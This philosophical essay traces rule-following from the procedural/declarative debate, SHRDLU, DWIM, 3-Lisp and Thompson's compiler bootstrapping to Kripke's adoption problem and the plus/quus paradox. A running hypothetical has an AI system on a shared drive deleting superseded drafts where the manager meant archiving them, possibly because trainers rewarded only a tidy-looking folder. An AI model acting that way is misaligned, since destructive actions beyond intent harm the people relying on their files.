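### Facts or procedures?

If a program needs both statements and something that works on them, its designer has to decide how much to put in each. AI researchers argued about this through the 1970s. A blog post, *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), describes the positions in their starkest form, with declarativists holding that all human knowledge is at root statements of fact and proceduralists holding that it is at root procedure, with no statements in it. The argument resembles Ryle's, and the University at Buffalo's reading list *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2008) puts his lecture first.

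At MIT, Goldstein and Papert took the procedural side in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*. They held that intelligence rests on using large amounts of varied knowledge procedurally, not on a few general principles. The best-known program built in this spirit was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which moved toy blocks about in a simulated world and discussed them in typed English. In a 1974 lecture, *SHRDLU*, Winograd contrasts it with systems that state their rules like equations and apply them with a uniform deduction procedure. SHRDLU's concept of clearing off a block, for example, is a small routine that checks whether anything is standing on the block, removes it if so, and repeats until the block is clear.

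Knowledge written as a procedure is ready for use, but only for the use its programmer had in mind. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU answered that it didn't know, because there was no example on the table and it could not inspect the programs that determined what it could do. When told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. McCarthy had already listed the advantages of both procedures and statements in 1958. Procedures run faster and assume no previous knowledge in the machine. Statements can combine with knowledge the machine already has, and because their order matters less, people can add afterthoughts.

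Carroll's regress settles very little of this dispute. It rules out a system made only of statements, but working declarative systems always had a deduction procedure, and a declarativist could say that the procedure is not part of the system's knowledge. Procedural systems could also be told things. When a user told SHRDLU that he owned every block that was not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid, it turned his sentence into new procedures for working out what he owned. It could then answer that the box, which had a pyramid in it, was not his. His statement had changed how the program worked, but only because Winograd had already supplied routines for making that change.

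### DWIM

SHRDLU also had to work out what people meant. In one command, the context made the meaning of "on top of" clear. When the next question used the same phrase and SHRDLU's rules of thumb gave no clear answer, the program offered two readings, "directly on the surface" and "anywhere on top of", and asked the user to choose. Both the rules of thumb and the tendency to ask when they failed were interpretive dispositions.

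Warren Teitelman added DWIM, short for "do what I mean", to a version of Lisp in 1968, according to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*. He wanted to relieve programmers of chores, and his *Automated programmering* (1972) lists repairing syntax errors, undoing changes and recovering from mistakes among the jobs a computer could take over. Despite its grand name, DWIM dealt with slips that another Lisp programmer could correct "without any information about the purpose of the program", according to the manual's section on *Automatic Error Correction*.

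A manual from Xerox's research centre, PARC, gives an example in which a user types `PRETTYPRNT`. Lisp has no function with that name, so the error triggers DWIM, which searches a list of functions the user often calls. It finds `PRETTYPRINT`, an extremely close match, tells the user about the substitution and runs that function. The *Interlisp-D Reference Manual* describes two settings for corrections inside programs. On CAUTIOUS, DWIM asks for approval first, and on TRUSTING it goes ahead. A few kinds of correction, such as separating two words run together, always need approval.

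"Do what I mean" (DWIM) was the name of some code, not a sentence that users gave the computer. The code determined what counted as the user's meaning, which was roughly the familiar name with the nearest spelling. Teitelman chose that interpretation, and it suited him best. According to the *DWIM* entry in FOLDOC, a computing dictionary, he wrote the code to fix his own typing errors, and it often "would make hash of anyone else's typos" if their style of mistake was different. The machine stopped at one interpretation, so its users faced no regress, but the interpretation was sometimes wrong.

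DWIM also relied on very little of what people ordinarily call meaning. A similar program on the office's shared drive could correct "claer out the old files" to "clear out the old files", but it could not determine whether a contract still in force counts as old.

### The reflective tower

An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries it out as it goes. Teaching notes at the University at Buffalo compare it to a conference interpreter, who translates sentence by sentence. Because an interpreter is itself a program, something has to run it too. In a language called 3-Lisp, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith deliberately created an endless series of interpreters, each run by the next.

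Smith wanted programs that could examine and change the way they were running. He compares such a program to a canoeist who capsizes in rapids, swims ashore and works out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what he was doing when he capsized, and his conclusions have to affect how he paddles afterwards. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith (1984) therefore gives each program access to its interpreter, which is itself a 3-Lisp program. The user's program runs at level 0. The interpreter at level 1 runs that program, a second copy of the interpreter at level 2 runs the first, and so on without end. Smith calls this a reflective tower.

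The user can write procedures that run one level up, as part of the interpreter. Jim des Rivières, who worked with Smith at Xerox, gives an example in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (1984). A one-line procedure called QUIT discards the interpreter's record of what it was going to do next. When the user runs QUIT, the level 1 interpreter ends and level 2 responds instead.

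No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, and none has to. For an ordinary program, the level 1 interpreter processes the user's code, which could be anything. The level 2 interpreter processes only the interpreter's own text, and so does every level above it. Des Rivières calls such levels boring. He measures how far up a program's interesting activity reaches with a number D, the lowest number such that every level above D is boring:

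- An ordinary program has D = 1.
- A program that places its own code in the level 1 interpreter has D = 2, because level 2 now has unfamiliar code to process.
- Each further level that the user's code reaches raises D by one.

Suppose engineers have an ordinary, finite program G that can run anything with D = 1. G is not hard to write, since 3-Lisp without its special feature is a fairly conventional language. To run a program with D = 3, they put two real copies of the interpreter between it and G. The copy at level 1 runs a D = 3 program, so its D is 2. The copy at level 2 runs the level 1 copy, so its D is 1, and G can run it directly. In general, a program with D = n needs n − 1 copies, and G does the work of all the levels above them.

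Usually nobody knows D in advance. G can begin by assuming D is 1 and start over with one more copy whenever it reaches code it can't handle. This always works eventually if D is finite, but each layer of interpretation can make a program many times slower. The practical version therefore shifts between levels as it runs. When something interesting happens one level up, G constructs the state that the missing interpreter would have been in and continues from it. It can do this because an interpreter that has only been running its own text accumulates no history, so its state is always the same. When nothing interesting is happening at that level anymore, G drops back down. Smith reports that this program takes about 50 lines.

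The tower is less like Carroll's notebook than it first appears. Achilles can't write Z until he has dealt with every earlier demand, and there is always one more. In 3-Lisp no result depends on running the boring levels, because G directly produces what they would have produced. Des Rivières and Smith had to write G as a separate, closed program rather than derive it from the tower. They explain in a joint draft that they could not simply translate the 3-Lisp interpreter into machine code, because users can make it run procedures of their own.

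G is also text, so another interpreter could run it. In a draft from 1983, des Rivières describes an everyday tower of this kind, in which microcode (the most basic program in some processors) runs a machine-language program, which runs a program in the beginners' language BASIC. He asks in a note whether the same vocabulary could describe what makes the microcode run, or whether the next level is fundamentally different. In the 1984 version he answers that one level runs "by the hardware", where there is "no further program, and therefore no question of who runs it". The hardware runs without using a drawing of its circuits, though an engineer could make a complete one.

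People can write down any interpreter as data for a machine to read, but every working machine must also run something that it does not read. Designers can decide which part goes unread, and it can differ between machines. Some computers of the period, known as Lisp machines, used Lisp as their machine language and needed no separate interpreter for it. The unread part can also come from training instead of being written by a person.

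### What the compiler's source leaves out

The part that runs can also contain information that is missing from the text describing it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave a small example involving the compiler for the programming language C in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler turns source code, which people write, into a binary, which the machine runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing binary to compile each new version.

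C programmers type `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The machine stores that character as a number, which is 10 in ASCII. The line that handles `\n` in the compiler's source amounts to "if the character after the backslash is n, return `\n`". This circular definition works because the binary that compiles the line already replaces `\n` with the right number.

Thompson explains how such a line gets started, using `\v`, the code for a vertical tab:

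1. A programmer adds the line "if the character is v, return `\v`". The existing binary rejects it, because `\v` is not yet part of the language it accepts.
2. The programmer looks up the vertical tab in an ASCII chart, finds that it is 11, and writes "return 11" instead. The binary accepts this, and the result becomes the new official compiler.
3. The programmer changes the line back to "return `\v`". The new binary compiles it correctly, and so will its successors.

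After the third step, the number 11 no longer appears in the source. Thompson calls this as close to a "learning" program as he has seen, and writes that "you simply tell it once".

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Rust, a more recent language. In *Whence '\n'?*, Rodarmor looked for the place where the Rust compiler gets the number 10 for a new line and found only the circular definition. The earliest versions of the compiler were written in another language, OCaml, and they too got the value from the compiler that built them. Rodarmor found the number in the source code of the OCaml compiler. By the time he wrote, at least 81 releases of the Rust compiler had passed it on from binary to binary.

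The line "if the character is v, return `\v`" works like the office manager's "read that clause as I mean it". Each leaves the meaning of a term to whatever the system already does with it. Suppose Thompson's programmer had misread the chart and typed 12. The finished source would be the same and would still compile, but every later compiler built this way would put 12 wherever somebody typed `\v`. A programmer would have to compare the compiler's output with the chart to find the mistake, because it would not appear in the current source.

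## Rules that cannot be acquired by being told (1974–2026)

Thompson's programmer had to tell the C compiler about the vertical tab only once, because the compiler could already take a number from its source and use it. In a 1974 seminar at Princeton, Saul Kripke asked what happens when a person lacks the means to use what he is told. Kripke was criticizing Quine, who had used a regress to argue that logic cannot rest on convention but later wrote that people could revise even the laws of logic in response to experience. Hilary Putnam then proposed dropping one such law to make sense of quantum mechanics. Kripke replied that nobody can adopt a logic the way a physicist adopts a hypothesis, because drawing any consequences from a hypothesis already requires logic.

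The argument stayed unpublished for decades. Romina Padró set it out at length in a 2015 dissertation, *What the Tortoise Said to Kripke*, and it became known as the adoption problem. In January 2024 *Mind*, which had printed Carroll's dialogue, published Kripke's 1974 Pittsburgh lecture, *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024), with several replies.

### The raven in the dark room

Kripke imagines a man (Padró calls him Harry) who lacks universal instantiation, the rule for inferring a statement about one thing from a statement about everything of its kind. Kripke tells Harry that all ravens are black, and Harry believes him. But Harry does not conclude that a particular raven, locked in a dark room where he can't see it, is black.

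So Kripke tells Harry that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and Harry believes that too. Harry agrees that "All ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "This raven is black" is an instance of it. Kripke says that the first statement therefore implies the second. Harry answers, "I don't really think that I've got to accept that" (quoted in Cohnitz and Nicolai, *How to Adopt a Logic*, 2021).

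To reach the conclusion by following what Kripke told him, Harry would have to reason roughly as follows. The steps are from Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*:

1. If you accept a universal statement, accept each of its instances.
2. So if you accept the universal statement "All ravens are black", accept each of its instances.
3. You do accept it.
4. So accept each instance of "All ravens are black".
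5. So if "This raven is black" is an instance of that statement, accept "This raven is black".
6. It is an instance.
7. So accept "This raven is black".

Lines 4 and 7 follow by modus ponens, which Harry can use. Lines 2 and 5 follow by universal instantiation, which he never uses. Line 1 is about all universal statements, so applying it to one of them already takes universal instantiation. Harry knows which statements are universal and which are their instances, so he isn't confused about grammar.

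Now suppose that Harry can instantiate but never uses modus ponens. He accepts "It is night" and "If it is night, it is dark", and somebody tells him the rule:

1. Whenever you accept a conditional and also accept its if-part, accept its then-part.
2. So if you accept "It is night" and "If it is night, it is dark", accept "It is dark".
3. You accept both.
4. So accept "It is dark".

Harry gets as far as line 3 and stops, because getting from lines 2 and 3 to line 4 takes modus ponens. He is in the Tortoise's position, but Kripke doesn't need Carroll's endless list, because Harry fails at the first attempt. He can't apply the statement of the rule without using the rule itself. Padró puts the problem as a dilemma. If someone already infers by such a rule, he has no need to adopt it, and if he doesn't, he can't adopt it.

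### Why most rules are different

Most rules do not raise this difficulty. Fiore describes a girl called Carrie who uses modus ponens and universal instantiation but has never inferred "x or y" from "x". Her teacher convinces her that if she accepts any statement x, she should accept "x or y" for any y. Carrie substitutes "My name is Carrie" for x and "0 = 1" for y, notes that she accepts the first, and concludes that her name is Carrie or 0 = 1. She has begun to reason by the new rule, and the rules she already used were enough to draw this conclusion from a statement of it.

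The difference lies in how people state rules. The statement of a rule is general, because the rule covers many cases, and conditional, because it specifies what to do if certain conditions hold. Applying it takes universal instantiation, to get from the general statement to the case at hand, and modus ponens, to get from the conditions to the action. Anyone who has these two rules can use them to apply the statement of a third. Kripke also thought his argument covered adjunction, the rule for joining two accepted statements with "and", because a reasoner may have to combine several conditions before acting on them.

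Kripke drew the broader conclusion that people have to reason intuitively in order to set up or follow any system of rules, so they cannot discard their intuitions and start again from a list. He expected people to reply that nobody can adopt a small basic logic but anybody can adopt the large remainder, and he thought this reply missed the point. Fiore answers that Carrie can go against her intuitions one rule at a time. At nine, she learns at school that anything follows from a contradiction. This strikes her as odd, but she accepts it on her teacher's authority and correctly infers that 0 = 1 from the assumption that the president is both good and not good. Fiore seems right about this, but Carrie still relies on intuitive reasoning at every step.

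### Adopting a rule and being caused to have it

A blow to the head could give Harry the missing rule if it rearranged his brain in the right way. He would then infer that the raven is black, but he would not have adopted the rule. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Padró (2024) describes adoption as having two phases. A person accepts a principle and then, because they accept it, develops a practice of inferring by it. She excludes training and cases where the acceptance merely happens to trigger the practice. Harry's acceptance of the principle must be both his only reason for inferring as he does and the only explanation of why he does so.

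Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, uses an imaginary pill to distinguish adopting a rule from merely acquiring it. Oshi, who never learned to infer "Q" from "P or Q" and "not P", takes a pill that alters his brain until he can. He acquires the rule deliberately and knows what he is doing, but he does not adopt it, because no statement of the rule guided him. Even if the pill displayed the rule to him while it worked, he would not adopt it unless he used what it displayed.

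Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, accept that blows and surgery don't count but object to the exclusion of training. They rely on the psychology of skill, which, like Ryle, separates knowing that from knowing how. A high jumper learning the Fosbury Flop starts with instructions to run at the greatest speed they can control, plant the foot at about 20 degrees to the bar, and arch the back. With practice the movements become automatic, and the jumper may forget the instructions. No skill comes from accepting a description alone, so Padró's restriction would make it impossible to learn high jumping or typing from instructions, let alone logic.

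Devitt at first thought that Harry could train himself in the same way, by repeatedly obeying the order "infer an instance from a universal statement you believe". Roberts persuaded him that this fails. The order does not specify when to obey it, so Harry would collect conclusions about things that don't interest him and still fail to reach one about the raven when he wanted to. A better order would be something like "whenever you want to know about a thing, believe that it is an F, and believe that all Fs are G, infer that it is G". But that order is general and conditional, so to obey it Harry would already need the ability he is trying to acquire.

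Devitt and Roberts solve this by having Harry hire a coach. Harry believes that all the animals in a certain film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, and wants to know about Alex. The coach says, "Infer that Alex talks", and Harry obeys. This order is about one animal and has no "if" in it. After many such exercises, Harry starts making these inferences without prompting. Devitt and Roberts call this a rational way to acquire the rule, because Harry hired the coach on the basis of a principle he had accepted.

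Hiring the coach was sensible, but the principle explains only why Harry turned up for lessons. He could have learned just as much if a friend had signed him up and he had never heard of the principle. During the lessons, the coach applies the rule to each case by choosing the premises and working out what follows. The coach may have learned the rule from another coach, as one Rust compiler got the number for the newline character from the compiler before it, but someone must already be using the rule for the lessons to start. Harry also has to understand the word "infer". Devitt and Roberts say in a note that he must already make inferences of other kinds, or he would think the coach was asking him to associate one sentence with another.

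### Using part of a rule to acquire the rest

The Harry of the example has never instantiated a universal statement. Real people who disagree about logic have, and Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that the adoption problem hardly affects them. Most serious proposals to change logic would drop or restrict a rule. Intuitionists, for example, stop using the law that every statement is either true or false. When someone wants to add a rule, Cohnitz and Nicolai think it is enough to have modus ponens and a modest form of instantiation, the ability to put particular sentences into a pattern such as "from 'not not P', infer 'P'". They add that anyone who speaks a language already has this ability, since people who understand "Sam kisses Martin" also understand "Martin kisses Sam".

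This last step needs more argument. The ability to recombine words lets Harry construct the sentence "This raven is black" and recognise it as an instance of the pattern, but he could do that from the start. He still has to accept the instance because he accepts the pattern, and a person can understand two sentences about kissing without inferring either of them from anything. Cohnitz and Nicolai also concede that a reasoner starting with nothing could not adopt modus ponens.

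Fiore illustrates what a partial ability can do with Barry, who instantiates universal statements about statements but suspends judgement about the instances of all others. He will infer from "All contradictions are false" that a given contradiction is false, but he won't infer anything about a particular raven from "All ravens are black". When someone tells him the full rule, he can work through all seven lines of the derivation above and reach a conclusion about a bird. He can instantiate both line 1 and line 4, because line 1 is about universal statements and line 4 is about the instances of one. By Padró's definition he has not adopted universal instantiation, because he was already making some inferences that fit it. Fiore calls what Barry does "weak adoption" and argues that this is the notion that matters for whether people can change how they reason. Barry does seem to have changed,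 since he now has views about ravens that he lacked before.

Nava generalizes this. In his example, Irene, a chess novice, knows how a knight moves but has to work it out: two squares up, one to the right, the square is empty, so the move is legal. An experienced player sees the move at once. Nava defines an inference as taking a single mental step, so when Irene reasons her way to a move, she is applying other rules to a statement of the knight rule, not yet using the rule itself. She has adopted the rule only when, after enough repetitions, she no longer needs the intermediate steps or the statement.

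In general, the intermediate steps require six rules. Suppose Irene wants to learn that, for any sentences A and B, if "A" and "not both A and B" are true, then "not B" is true. She accepts "Gingerface is a cat" and "Gingerface isn't both a cat and a dog".

| Rule | The step it permits here |
|---|---|
| Universal instantiation | Applying the general statement to "Gingerface is a cat" and "Gingerface is a dog" |
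| Competence with syntax | Identifying "Gingerface isn't both a cat and a dog" as the negation of their conjunction |
| Truth introduction | Going from each premise to the statement that the premise is true |
| Adjunction | Joining those two statements with "and" |
| Modus ponens | Concluding that "Gingerface isn't a dog" is true |
| Truth elimination | Concluding that Gingerface isn't a dog |

Learning the knight's move takes only universal instantiation, adjunction and modus ponens, because it is not a rule about sentences.

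Irene can manage with limited versions of the six rules, so Nava does not conclude that everyone must have all six before learning any others. Suppose Irene uses modus ponens except when the conclusion would itself be a conditional. She accepts "It is Sunday" and "If it is Sunday, then if the gate is shut, the office is closed", but she doesn't infer "If the gate is shut, the office is closed". Someone then tells her the full rule in terms of truth: if x is true and "if x then y" is true, then y is true. Applied to her two sentences, the rule is that if both are true, then "If the gate is shut, the office is closed" is true. The last part of that statement describes a conditional as true, but it is not itself a conditional, so she can infer it with her limited modus ponens. Truth elimination then lets her infer "If the gate is shut, the office is closed".

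Nava argues that no limited version is the smallest that works, because one can always construct a narrower one that still works. Learning also takes only a finite number of practice runs, so Irene needs only a finite stock of inferences, as long as they are numerous and varied enough. In that sense, none of the six rules is strictly indispensable.

Nava admits that someone with no instances at all of a basic rule could not adopt it, so this result does not help Kripke's original Harry. Another problem is that Irene's practice runs fit many patterns besides the one she is supposed to learn, as the first numbers did for Wittgenstein's pupil. Nava says that the statement of the rule picks out the right pattern, but that helps only if Irene reads the statement correctly. Nava also grants that it is an empirical question whether practising part of a pattern would give her all of it.

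### What Harry means by "all"

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, find two weak points in Kripke's argument. First, it assumes that Harry must have the habit of instantiating before he hears the rule, but hearing the rule might conceivably give him the ability to apply it and the ability it describes at the same moment. Second, it assumes that people follow a rule by inferring from it what they should do. They doubt this because of ordinary cases. For example, a tennis player decides to come to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second, and he keeps to this without working out at each point what his policy requires. If the statement of a rule can guide people this directly, Harry need not go through the seven lines.

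They then raise a different problem, which they think survives both objections. Kripke's principle contains the word "every" or "all", and Harry has to understand that word to follow the principle. He understands "all" well enough to look at a plate and correctly report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but nothing in his understanding takes him from an "all" statement to a particular case. So when he reads "all universal statements imply all their instances", his understanding of the sentence doesn't lead him to start instantiating. If he starts anyway, the sentence must have changed what he means by "all", which means it triggered the new practice without guiding him to it. The same problem arises for any logical word that has to be used in stating its own rules.

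Nava answers that a learner can use the inferences she already makes with a word to acquire new ones, as Irene did with "if". This works for Irene and Barry, but not for someone who draws no conclusions at all from "all". Boghossian and Wright could also say that Irene's limited "if" was already close to the full one.

Their version of the adoption problem is the closest to the shared drive case, where the system interprets the manager's word "mean" however it already does. If that interpretation is badly off, her clause gives the system no reason to change it. If it is only slightly off, the system may be able to improve it using the parts it gets right, much as Barry did.

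### What it takes to infer

Neither the tennis player nor Harry after his lessons consults a rule, which raises the question of what makes Harry's new habit inference. One thought can regularly follow another without being inferred from it. Someone whose roof once leaked on a Sunday might think "the roof will leak" whenever she thinks "it is Sunday", without regarding the day as a reason to expect a leak.

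Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, proposes the Taking Condition, under which a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The woman with the roof does not meet this condition. The condition fits how people usually think of reasoning, and it explains why they hold one another responsible for bad inferences but not for stray associations.

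It also leads back to Carroll. If taking A and B to support Z means believing that they do, that belief is more or less the Tortoise's C, and the person still has to get from A, B and the belief to Z. If she does so by inferring, she must also take this larger set of premises to support Z, and so on. Boghossian suggests that she takes the premises to support the conclusion by following a rule of inference. But if following a rule means inferring what it requires, every inference needs another one before it. Boghossian and Wright conclude that inferring cannot always be rule-following if rule-following always involves inferring. Boghossian has considered treating rule-following as a basic mental capacity that philosophers cannot analyse further. This would stop the regress but, like Kant's appeal to talent, would explain little.

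Some philosophers keep the Taking Condition but deny that the taking comes before the inference. *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* (Blake-Turner 2020) argues that a reasoner commits herself to the premises' supporting the conclusion by drawing it, much as someone who says "I hereby promise" makes the promise by saying so. Eric Marcus likewise holds that to infer is already to be conscious that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The reasoner then has no separate belief to apply. This also explains why it sounds strange to say "It is night, so it is dark, but its being night is no reason to think so." But it doesn't explain how anyone becomes able to perform such an act, which is what Harry needed.

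Devitt and Roberts drop the condition. They hold that a premise is a reason for a conclusion simply because it plays a premise's part in a process that a rule governs. The reasoner doesn't also have to think that the premise supports the conclusion. They compare reasoning with touch typing, which a typist starts on purpose but doesn't supervise key by key. Their model of such a process is an old mechanical calculator, whose gears add by a rule that isn't written down anywhere inside it.

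Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, try to keep something of both views. They put "bare inferential transitions" at the core of inference. In these, the mind passes from one sentence-like thought to another under a rule built into its architecture, meaning its standing organisation rather than the thoughts it contains. They argue that a person who makes such a transition implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion, and does so explicitly if she is also disposed to endorse the transition. The woman with the leaking roof does neither, because something that once happened on a Sunday links her two thoughts, and no rule connects thoughts of those forms.

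This account is the most useful for deciding what a reasoning system must contain, because it ends the regress with something an engineer could in principle build. It requires less of inference than Boghossian does. A mind that made only bare transitions would infer without ever considering whether its inferences were good. Many animals may reason this way, and so may people much of the time.

### How little has to be in place

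The replies to Kripke reduce how much logic a reasoner must have before being told anything, but none of them reduces it to zero. Carrie needs modus ponens and universal instantiation. Barry needs only some of universal instantiation, and Irene needs only a few varied inferences with each of the basic rules that the lesson uses. Two learners could start with different inferences and end up with the same logic. The rules involved can be stated, and logicians have stated all six of Nava's, but no system can get its first ability to use statements from a statement.

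People did not learn to infer by being told rules either. According to Devitt and Roberts, human ancestors made inferences for millions of years before the Greeks wrote down any principles of logic, and they owed the ability mostly to evolution and experience. Cohnitz and Nicolai think Quine can accept Kripke's point about a first logic, since he had already allowed that people might follow rules in their behaviour long before putting them into words.

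A reasoner who cannot use a statement may still change on hearing it. Boghossian and Wright allow that merely hearing Kripke's principle might cause Harry to start instantiating, though they think this would take something like a miracle. A long course of training is more reliable. But a statement's content explains which rule someone acquires when the statement guides them, as it guided Carrie, and need not explain it when the statement only triggers a change. The same sentence could as easily have led Harry to instantiate for ravens but not for swans, and the result of the coach's lessons depends on which exercises the coach happens to choose.

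## Whether a disposition settles which rule is followed (1982–2026)

Suppose Harry's lessons have taught him to draw conclusions about ravens without prompting. He needs no further statements, because he has acquired a disposition. But his coach could set only a limited number of exercises, and many different rules fit all of them. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asks what makes it true that someone is following one of those rules and not another. He takes the problem from Wittgenstein's remarks on the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, and presents the argument as it struck him.

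### Plus and quus

Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary, since everyone has some limit of this kind.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

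All her earlier sums involved numbers below 57, so they fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using the word as she always has, she should answer 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 might be correct. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but challenges whether it is the right answer to the question "68 + 57?", which it is if "+" means plus. The sceptic grants the woman a perfect memory and lets her cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's hypothesis is crazy, but argues that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. That fact has to single out plus and show why she is justified in answering 125.

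She might reply that she learned as a child to add x and y by counting out x marbles and y marbles, pushing the two heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she has always meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. She can explain "count" in other words, but the sceptic can find odd meanings for those words too. This is the same as the intent regress, but with a sum instead of an office instruction.

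The quus problem also arises for the shared drive. Suppose the system has archived superseded drafts every time the manager asked, and no folder so far has held more than 10,000 files. It may be following the rule "archive superseded drafts" or, equally, the rule "archive superseded drafts in folders of up to 10,000 files, and delete them in larger ones". If it then deletes the drafts in a folder of 12,000 files, it is unclear whether it has misapplied the first rule or correctly applied the second.

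### Three objections to dispositions

The obvious answer to the sceptic is that the woman was disposed to say "125" before anyone asked her, whereas somebody who meant quus would have been disposed to say "5". This answer rules out quus as Kripke first defines it, but he raises three objections to the general idea that people mean whatever function fits their dispositions.

First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore redefine the rival function to agree with addition for all numbers she could ever handle and give 5 for the rest, and her dispositions will fit both functions.

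People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Smith who regularly forgets to carry, and so answers "28" to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function his answers fit, he never gets a sum wrong, because he is correctly computing an unusual function that resembles addition without carrying.

Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" determines what she should say. He thinks nearly all the other objections come down to this one. Philosophers dispute whether meaning creates such obligations, but most who deny it still accept that people can apply a word correctly or incorrectly, and that is enough for the first two objections.

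### Ideal conditions and broken machines

Defenders of dispositions often reply that the relevant disposition is the one people would show in ideal conditions. They say that with a bigger brain and a longer life, the woman would give the sum of any two numbers. Kripke answers that nobody knows what she would do if someone stuffed extra matter into her brain. She might go insane, or start to follow a quus-like rule. One could add the condition that she still carries out her intentions about "+", but the sceptic asked what those intentions are.

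Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never occur. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of glass, but a woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody concludes from this that she has the capacity to be world champion.

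Jared Warren deals with mistakes by looking at what people reliably answer when they are clear-headed, and not drunk, exhausted or badly hung over. This explains ordinary slips, but it doesn't help with Smith if he also forgets to carry when sober and well rested. The Stanford Encyclopedia also objects that a clear-headed person might reliably give sums while meaning some other function, and so be reliably wrong. Warren would have to rule this out without mentioning what the person means.

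For the system on the shared drive, this approach would count as correct whatever the system does when nothing interferes. That is a sensible way to judge some failures. If the list of 12,000 files was too long for the system to hold in memory, and it archives the same drafts when they arrive in smaller batches, it is reasonable to say it was trying to archive them. But if it deletes drafts from large folders even when nothing interferes, this standard counts the deletion as correct.

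Engineers would more naturally ask whether the machine is malfunctioning. Kripke discussed this question in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes from a transcript. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are below an enormous number N, and zero otherwise. A machine that outputs zero for larger numbers could be a broken multiplier or a working nultiplier. Whether it is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to be running, and its physical make-up alone does not settle that. People seldom notice the difficulty because they know what the machine's designers wanted. If the same machine had fallen from the sky, they would have no basis for deciding which program it was supposed to run. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987) argues in reply that a small addition to the standard account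 of physical computation avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity.

The designers' intentions seem to be the right standard for judging whether an AI system is what they set out to build. But those intentions do not show which rule the system has acquired, since training may have produced something the designers never intended. Burgess remarks that one cannot ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. One can ask a language model, but its answer is more text, and the sceptic can give "multiplying" an odd meaning there as easily as when the woman says it.

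### Function and naturalness

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) looks for the standard in biology. Male hoverflies intercept females in flight by a rule that relates their turn to the speed at which an image moves across the eye. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe Millikan's reply to a sceptic who proposes a "quoverfly" rule. This rule is the same except that the fly must destroy itself if the image moves at certain speeds that no fly has encountered. The quoverfly rule fits every past successful chase, but Millikan says that "it is not because their behavior coincided with that rule" that earlier males caught females, so following it is not one of the hoverfly's biological purposes. Similarly, following quus does not explain why people survived and passed on their abilities.

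This develops the idea behind Sellars's bees, and it handles mistakes well. A fly can be supposed to follow a rule that sometimes leads it astray, because the standard comes from the history of the behaviour rather than its current results. The argument is weaker on cases that have never arisen. No hoverfly ever met the forbidden speeds, so a rule that covered only the speeds flies did meet would explain their success equally well. Millikan can say that the general rule is the better explanation, and it probably is, but the sceptic will then ask why a simpler explanation should determine what the fly is supposed to do.

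For an AI system, training plays the role of natural selection, so the standard would be whatever made its behaviour succeed in training. If trainers rewarded archiving because the drafts could still be recovered, deleting them is a mistake. If the trainers checked only whether the folder looked tidy, deletion serves the same purpose, and the manager cannot use Millikan's account to call it a mistake.

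David Lewis argued in 1983 that some rules are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks of them. Cases of adding resemble one another in a way that cases of quadding do not, because quadding means doing one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. Lewis calls quadding "worse by a disjunction". When someone's behaviour fits both rules, he takes her to intend the more natural one. Burgess compares this to a gem-cutter's tap, which is too slight to mark out a whole plane but splits the crystal along one that was already there.

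Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and functions on numbers. Lewis's critics also point out that the woman knows what she means by "plus" without first comparing how natural different functions are. Burgess finds the proposal hard to believe.

If Lewis is right, we can reject the 10,000-file cut-off, and deleting the drafts was a mistake. But naturalness is much less useful for choosing between sensible readings. "Unopened for a year" is a neater rule than "no longer needed by anyone here, except for contracts still in force", but the manager meant something closer to the second.

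### Correction and a sense of fit

Kripke reads Wittgenstein as conceding that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus, and as explaining instead when other people may say that she does. They may say so if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. Such agreement is useful because people rely on it, as when a customer who asks a grocer for five apples relies on the grocer to use "five" as other people do. The answers of someone considered entirely alone can't be checked against other people's, so whatever seems right to her is right.

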